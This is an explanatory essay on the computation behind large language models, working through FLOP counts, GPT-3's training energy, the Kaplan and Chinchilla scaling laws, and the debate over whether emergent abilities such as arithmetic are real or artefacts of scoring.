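# The cost of computation in large language models, and whether more of it yields general reasoning

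## What a language model computes, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Almost all of their computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For about a decade, developers have improved the models mostly by increasing the amount of this computation, using bigger matrices and training on more text.

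People disagree about whether more computation will produce general reasoning. One side expects computation to hit limits of energy, hardware and money first. The other side holds that reasoning appears as computation grows, and that much of it has already appeared. To judge between them, it helps to know what the computation consists of and what resources each unit of it requires.

### From text to the next token

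A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. A token can be any mix of word-pieces, spaces and punctuation, according to *What is your GPU*, a guide by the Belgian chip-research institute imec. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector, a row of numbers, for each one.

Most leading models process these vectors with the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their smaller model represented each token as a vector of 512 numbers and passed the vectors through stacks of six layers. Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward step.

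Attention moves information between tokens. In a text that begins "The dogs in the garden", the next word should be "bark" rather than "barks" because "dogs", several tokens back, is plural. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the latest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If "dogs" gets a high weight, information about "dogs" flows into the latest token's vector.

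The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to widen it, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return it to its original width. In the 2017 model, the first matrix widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048. After the last layer, a final multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. In practice, the program saves the old keys and values, as *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) describes, so only the new token has to go through the matrices.

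### Two FLOP per parameter

The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, and training sets them. How much arithmetic does one token need? A product of two 2-by-2 matrices is small enough to do by hand. Let the first have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the result combines a row of the first with a column of the second:

- top left: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
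- top right: 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- bottom left: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
- bottom right: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

That makes eight multiplications and four additions. The usual convention counts eight additions, because a chip starts each entry from a running total of zero and adds every product to it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication, so the convention gives 16 FLOP against a strict count of 12. For matrices thousands of numbers wide the difference is negligible. (Methods that use fewer multiplications exist.)

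The first matrix can represent two tokens, each a vector of two numbers, and the second can represent four parameters. Multiplying the matrices uses each parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so the total is 2 tokens × 4 parameters × 2 operations = 16 FLOP. The same reasoning applies to a model of any size, which gives the standard rule that a pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

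The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that includes both parts. By that formula, the comparison adds about 5% to the work for a text of 1,024 tokens in a model whose vectors hold 1,600 numbers. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, the comparison would take as much work as everything the rule counts once the text reached about 120,000 tokens. So the rule works well for short and medium texts but gives too low a figure for very long ones, unless the model uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

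The other correction lowers the estimate. Many models split their feed-forward steps into "experts", separate blocks of parameters, and send each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, count towards the computation. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs about 100 billion FLOP per token rather than 2 trillion.

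### Chips, watts and watt-hours

None of the four entries in the worked example depends on the others, so four people could compute them at the same time. A large matrix product has millions of such entries. Graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers first built to compute many pixels at once, have thousands of small arithmetic units that can divide this work. The recurrent networks that preceded the transformer had to finish one word before starting the next. A transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together during training, so it suits these chips better. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

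Writing an answer is harder to do efficiently, because each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip must fetch every active parameter from memory for each token and does only one multiplication and one addition with it, so the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' tokens together, so that one fetch serves all of them. Even so, real workloads never reach a chip's advertised theoretical speed, as the research group EleutherAI notes in *Transformer Math*. Engineers call the fraction they do reach the utilisation.

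Four units are easy to mix up. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which researchers call a petaFLOP-day. Training the larger model of 2017 took a little over a quarter of a petaFLOP-day. A watt is also a rate, one joule of energy per second, while a watt-hour is an amount of energy, 3,600 joules. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives the number of operations it performs per joule.

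A lecture at the University of Illinois (2026) estimates the energy a model with a trillion parameters uses per word, assuming one multiplication per parameter and a chip that does 100 billion multiplications per joule. The result is 10 joules per word, as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in a second. A thousand words would take about 2.8 watt-hours. This estimate is only accurate to within a factor of about ten. It assumes that every parameter is active, so it is too high for mixture-of-experts models, and chips do far more operations per joule when the numbers have fewer digits.

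### Training, and computation at answer time

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The training program compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The size of the error is called the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

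Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries a task, something grades the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs the code. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning needs the most computation of the methods that follow pretraining. This is partly because the model may have to write thousands of tokens before it receives a single grade.

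A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model, which is a model trained to write long chains of thought, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean. Each token in that chain required another pass through the model and became input for the tokens after it.

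Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. By the 2-FLOP rule, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^13 FLOP to write a 100-token answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens in answering the same question, it uses a hundred times as much.

### Two claims about scale

General reasoning here means solving unfamiliar problems of several steps, across many fields, without training specific to each kind of problem. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on an AI safety forum, uses a similar definition, which requires careful step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in novel situations. The problems must be unfamiliar because, as the AI researcher François Chollet objects, a model that has seen a vast number of problems may only be matching new ones to old ones. Generality is a matter of degree,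 though. The same essay points out that people are not fully general reasoners either, and would do badly at seven-dimensional noughts and crosses without pen and paper.

"Scaling leads to general reasoning" can mean two things, and much of the argument goes wrong because people slide from one to the other.

The strong claim is that more computation is enough to produce general reasoning, with the same architecture and training objective. Branwen (2020) made the best-known case for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model trained to predict text first learns simple regularities, such as which letters are common and how words are spelled. The remaining regularities are harder to learn. To choose "she" over "he" in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model must connect a pronoun to a name, and getting this right improves its average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character.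 Even rarer errors involve cause and effect, or who in a story is still alive. Since human writing depends on reasoning, Branwen argued, a model that predicted it as well as people do would have to reason.

Branwen also saw the weak point in this argument. A low enough loss might require intelligence, but reaching it might take more text than exists, or models larger by an absurd factor.

The weak claim is that more computation is enough if developers may also change the training method. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a similar view. In a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clever techniques matter much less than computation, broad data, long training, and an objective that keeps improving results as the other three increase. He counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives.

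The weak claim cannot be refuted if every new invention counts as scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised this problem in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and asked of a wholly new training method, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" To keep the claim testable, a new method should count as scaling only if it turns computation into ability across many fields. Training a model separately for each kind of problem would not qualify.

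People disagree about whether reinforcement learning passes that test. Patel put it to Amodei that companies build practice environments to teach models to use spreadsheets or web browsers, while people pick these skills up as they go. Amodei replied that the purpose is breadth, because early language models generalised poorly when trained on a narrow range of fiction and much better when trained on the whole internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern.

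Recent progress fits the weak claim more easily than the strong one. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining. This doesn't refute the strong claim, because testing it would require a much larger pretraining run.

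*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) uses the labels "weak" and "strong" for different claims from the two above. Its weak claim is that error falls predictably with computation, and its strong claim is that new abilities then appear unexpectedly.

### The sceptic's argument

The case against scaling comes in many versions. Most of them rest on three premises:

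1. Each further gain needs exponentially more computation.
2. Computation has physical and economic limits.
3. Those limits arrive before general reasoning does.

It is well established that steady improvement in pretraining takes exponentially more computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when model and data are sized to match, the loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Amodei describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where scores on mathematics contests rise by equal steps each time the amount of training is multiplied by the same factor. People who believe that more computation yields general reasoning mostly accept this. They dispute how much reasoning improves with each step, because a small drop in loss may accompany a large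 gain in reasoning, as the pronoun example suggests.

Nor does anyone seriously deny that limits exist. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is an imagined debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic extrapolates from curves that Patel admits are loose, and estimates that a system able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. The believer answers that developers could scale up GPT-4, then the leading model, another 10,000 times before the cost reached one percent of the world's output, which is a generous limit but still a limit.

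The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about timing, that computation will reach its limits before models reason generally. Engineers can estimate how much computation the world can build and power, but nobody has a formula for how much general reasoning requires, since the scaling laws predict loss and contain no term for reasoning. The claim would be false if a model reasoned generally with an amount of computation that someone has already paid for. It would gain support if computation grew by large factors while performance on unfamiliar problems stayed flat. More efficient methods also change the comparison, because a system that does the same work with a tenth of the computation can be scaled up ten times as far before it reaches the same limit.

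## GPT-3: counting the arithmetic in one training run

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all of its parameters for every token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) published enough detail to calculate how much arithmetic the training took. Later developers have often kept this information secret. Brown, Mann and colleagues also used GPT-3 to test the prediction that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows.

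### Six FLOP per parameter per token

A forward pass through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works back layer by layer from the error in the final probabilities to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

Take a single parameter, w. In the forward pass, the program multiplies w by an input x and adds the product to an output, which makes 2 FLOP. When the backward pass reaches this layer, the program already knows how much the error would change if that output rose slightly. Call this number g. The program needs two more numbers:

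- **How the error depends on the parameter.** This is g × x. The program adds it up over many tokens and uses the total to adjust w.
- **How the error depends on the input.** This is g × w. The program adds it up over all the outputs that the input affects. The layer below needs the total as its own g.

Each takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and training takes 6 in all. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore about 6ND. Updating w afterwards takes a few more operations, but GPT-3's training program did that only once for every 3.2 million tokens.

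The rule is accurate enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted each type of operation separately for six models and got totals between 1% below and 10% above the rule's estimates. For GPT-3, including the comparison of queries with keys would add little more than 1% to the estimate, because the model's vectors were very wide (12,288 numbers) and its passages fairly short (2,048 tokens).

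GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the sum is:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The final training run of the largest GPT-3 model took about 3,650 petaFLOP-days, more than ten thousand times what the larger transformer of 2017 needed. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions for comparison, which added about 14%, based on the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Abandoned runs and early experiments would add an unknown amount.

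### Chip-days and electricity

Converting FLOP into time and energy requires several more numbers. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) supplies them, mostly from OpenAI's own measurements:

- The chips were Nvidia V100s, with a maximum speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. They achieved 24.6 trillion, a utilisation of about 20%.
- OpenAI used 10,000 of them.
- Each drew 330 watts, including its share of the memory, network equipment, fans and ordinary processors.
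- Cooling and power distribution in the building added 10%.

Dividing 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by 24.6 trillion FLOP/s gives 12.8 billion seconds on one chip, which is 148,000 days, or about 400 years. Ten thousand chips could do the same work in 14.8 days. The electricity used is 148,000 chip-days × 24 hours × 0.33 kilowatts × 1.10, or about 1,290 megawatt-hours.

This was a small amount of energy for a large company, about 0.01% of what Google used in 2019. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $130,000, which excludes the cost of the chips. The training run performed about 68 billion operations per joule.

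The result depends heavily on the utilisation. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated GPT-3's energy use before these measurements were available, and assumed that the chips ran at their full advertised speed of 130 trillion FLOP/s. That assumption gives about 28,000 chip-days, less than a fifth of the real figure. Any estimate based on advertised speed can be too low for the same reason.

Brown and colleagues estimate that the trained model uses around 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages of text. At that rate, the training run used as much electricity as writing about 320 million pages.

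### The scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model of this size would work. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had published the scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary's vectors, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured the loss on text that the models hadn't seen.

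The loss is an average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

When model and data were large enough not to hold each other back, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula fitted models whose training compute differed by a factor of 100 million. Similar laws held for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of data (exponent 0.095). The network's shape mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

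The figures given earlier follow from the exponent of 0.050. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times the computation, which is about a million times as much. If the loss starts at 3, an 11% fall raises the typical probability of the right token from 5% to about 7%.

GPT-3 tested the law well outside the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

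The laws also implied that they would eventually fail. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most new computation for larger models and comparatively little for more data. But the amount of data limits how low the loss can go, so at some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at about 10,000 petaFLOP-days, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that a model trained with that much computation might have learned all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 was already close to that point, at 3,650 petaFLOP-days.

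### Chinchilla's correction

Much of that contradiction came from Kaplan and colleagues' advice about data, which turned out to be wrong. They advised using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, varying the number of tokens for each size. They found that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in computation.

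To explain the disagreement between the two teams, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they should have. Most of Kaplan's models were also small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's and left the vocabulary's parameters out of the count, as Kaplan had. These two changes were enough to produce a result close to Kaplan's.

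DeepMind's formula for the loss has three terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little data. The published fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as much data. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

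| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests and needs a quarter of the arithmetic for each token it generates. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have made better use of GPT-3's compute by training a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

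However, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also did worse on tasks in mathematical induction and logical argument from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Individual tests are weak evidence, but these suggest that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at logic.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in the published fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and DeepMind's paper had also rounded the results too much. Its stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training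 runs.

The correction strengthened the main finding. DeepMind had estimated the best balance in three ways. One of them, the faulty formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper are ambiguous. They can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stays at about 20 to 1 under all three.

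### Whether the laws still hold

Research from 2026 mostly supports the general form of the laws but casts doubt on particular formulas and exponents. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to models near the recommended balance of data and parameters, then predicted the loss of models far from it. Kaplan's formula explained half of the variation, and Chinchilla's explained 78%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both. On one large set of training runs, it cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but it did little better than Chinchilla's formula on the most distant predictions.

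The fitting method matters too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examined a popular method that fits a parabola to models trained with equal compute. In tests of how well different methods recovered the exponents, its worst error was 716%, compared with 44% for the method that Besiroglu and colleagues had repaired. A company that runs such a study once, before an expensive training run, could not easily tell if its estimate was badly wrong.

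Nobody has a settled explanation of why the laws hold. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the data law from two statistical properties of language. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks, in which each step goes to a random neighbour on a network of 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one. Without an agreed theory, it's hard to say where the laws should stop holding. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes when they break down as a largely open question, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating them as local descriptions of the data rather than universal laws.

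Developers also have good reason to ignore the recommended balance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more data, because every answer is then cheaper.

### Ord's paradox

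In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asked why anyone found the scaling laws encouraging if halving the loss takes a million times the computation. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so Kaplan's law implies that the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In computer science, a method is already demanding if its computation grows as the third power of the problem's size, and Ord argued that a 20th power would normally count as a sign of failure.

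In Ord's view, better algorithms lower the whole curve but leave it just as steep. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that they cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Ord concluded that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord explains the paradox in economic terms. In 2020 the largest training runs were still cheap for large companies, so developers could increase spending by a factor of thousands before running out of money. The possible reward was also enormous, since a system that could do half of all human work would justify almost any training cost. Progress could therefore be fast each year even though each dollar bought little improvement.

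Another answer is that the loss may not be the right measure. Chinchilla's formula includes a floor, E, that no amount of computation can lower. For a model with GPT-3's size and data, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.01 on DeepMind's text. Since 1.82 of that is the floor, more computation could not halve the total again. When Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that one more halving would need another millionfold increase in computation, he was extending a curve that must flatten before it reaches that point.

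This seems to make matters worse, as Ord says of Chinchilla, but only the part of the loss above the floor can measure how much a model still has to learn. In the corrected formula, that part falls in proportion to C^−0.18 when model and data grow together. Ten times the computation removes about a third of it, and halving it takes about 50 times the computation rather than a million. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve quality. The estimate of 50 depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Even if the estimate is right, the computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of halvings.

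Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. On a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, the measured difference was about 4%, although Chinchilla may have seen more of that text in training. Chinchilla's MMLU score was nearly 8 percentage points higher than Gopher's.

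Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to an economy's total output, which grows smoothly without showing the inventions behind the growth. By the same comparison, a smooth fall in loss may hide new abilities, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that task scores are still much harder to predict than loss. Recent disappointment with large pretraining runs such as GPT-4.5 is mostly about abilities, so it doesn't show that the scaling laws for loss have failed.

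### The scaling hypothesis

The idea that computation matters more than clever design is older than GPT-3. The best-known case for it is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". In chess, researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, which lost to programs that simply searched through more moves. Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they assumed a fixed amount of computation, when its cost was falling exponentially. Building in human knowledge helps during a single project, but much more computation becomes available soon afterwards.

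Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train language models has grown about fourfold each year. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, would give growth of about 1.4 times a year. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more money, but spending can't keep growing for as long as chips can keep getting cheaper.

Branwen applied the idea to GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities as they take in more data and computation, even at a scale that is trivial for the world economy. A fortnight on 10,000 chips, with $130,000 worth of electricity, is certainly trivial on that scale. Branwen was impressed that such a large increase in size had not run into diminishing returns. Measured by loss, returns did diminish, exactly as Kaplan's law predicted, so the claim must be about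 the model's abilities.

Earlier models usually needed extra training for each task, but GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. It scored 86.4% this way on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the previous record was 68.0%. It could also do some arithmetic with small numbers. But it did badly on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using questions picked to mislead language models. It scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three parts, where guessing would score about 33%. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most early readers found the model disappointing, with moderate gains for an absurd increase in size.

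Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear example of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use huge amounts of computation, but objected that they learn by imitating what people have written, which still relies on human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them. Recent reasoning models learn partly in this way, through reinforcement learning, but that training starts from a model trained on human text.

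The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the loss may keep falling but doubts that intelligence will follow. It predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning, but that abstract reasoning itself would remain weak compared with their other abilities. The loss can't settle that disagreement because, as Branwen's pronoun example suggests, difficult reasoning barely affects the average. Settling it requires testing models of different sizes on problems with checkable answers.

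## Abilities that appeared with size: the arithmetic and BIG-bench results

In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on addition. They gave each model 2,000 random problems, with 50 solved examples in the input to show the format, and counted only answers that were exactly right. The training compute in the table comes from the 6ND rule, with 300 billion tokens for every size.

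| Parameters | Training FLOP | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.3 × 10^20 | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% |
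| 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 100% | 80.4% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% across the six smallest models, even though they spanned a more than fiftyfold range in size. Those results alone would have given little reason to expect the largest model to reach 80%.

Memorised sums probably don't explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

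Other skills grew more steadily. On anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters of a word in place, scores rose from 2% to 40% across the same eight models. The jump in addition therefore needs its own explanation.

### Emergent abilities and the computation they took

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

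"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects examples from several families of models, many of them from the more than 200 tests in BIG-bench. On four BIG-bench tasks, scores rose above chance at roughly similar model sizes: arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Other examples are techniques that only help large models, such as asking for a chain of thought. The table gives the smallest model that showed each ability. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

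| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written working in eight-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from a chain of thought in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
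| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row is the best evidence here for the strong claim about scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM changed neither the architecture nor the objective in this way. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, stayed near chance, but the version trained with about eight times as much compute scored well above chance.

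These figures don't measure how much computation an ability requires, though. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the smaller PaLM model, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute than GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, beat chance when they did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens might explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiments that could separate the causes.

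### How scoring can create a jump

The jumps may come from the scoring rather than from the models, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
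|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

A model with 20% accuracy per digit is twice as accurate as guessing, but it gets only about one answer in 3,000 right, so it could easily score zero on a test of 2,000 problems. As accuracy per digit improves, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

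Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. The usual score gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and zero otherwise. A model could raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 40% and still score zero because a wrong option is at 41%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. With this scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than guessing would.

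"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-bench and found that at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods produced a sudden jump in performance as models grew. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two of these methods, all-or-nothing multiple-choice scoring and exact match of a written answer. This percentage is weaker evidence if most tasks use those two methods anyway. A more direct test rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps again disappeared.

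Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any:

- **Compressing photographs.** Small networks compressed images and reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, and the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability.
- **Recognising handwritten characters.** Transformers improved gradually at naming one character at a time. When a model got credit only for naming every character in a sequence correctly, the improvement looked abrupt.

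Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some reported jumps appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

The arithmetic evidence also has a gap between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, where the scores rose, because OpenAI's public service offered only four model sizes at the time and none in that range. Brown and colleagues' table includes a 13-billion-parameter model, which allows a rough check. If every answer to a three-digit sum had three equally difficult digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score. This gives 0.11 for the smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 0.1 over a fiftyfold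 increase in size, then by more than 0.2 over the next doubling. These figures are only approximate, because real digits aren't equally difficult or independent and many of the answers have four digits. But they suggest that the acceleration was real and that exact-match scoring exaggerated it.

### Does a smooth measure make the ability predictable?

Even if accuracy per digit rises smoothly, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because people who need a sum need every digit to be right. One wrong step can also ruin a computer program or a proof. If a task takes 100 steps and any error spoils it, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right succeeds about 90% of the time. A small, smooth improvement in reliability can therefore make a useless system useful.

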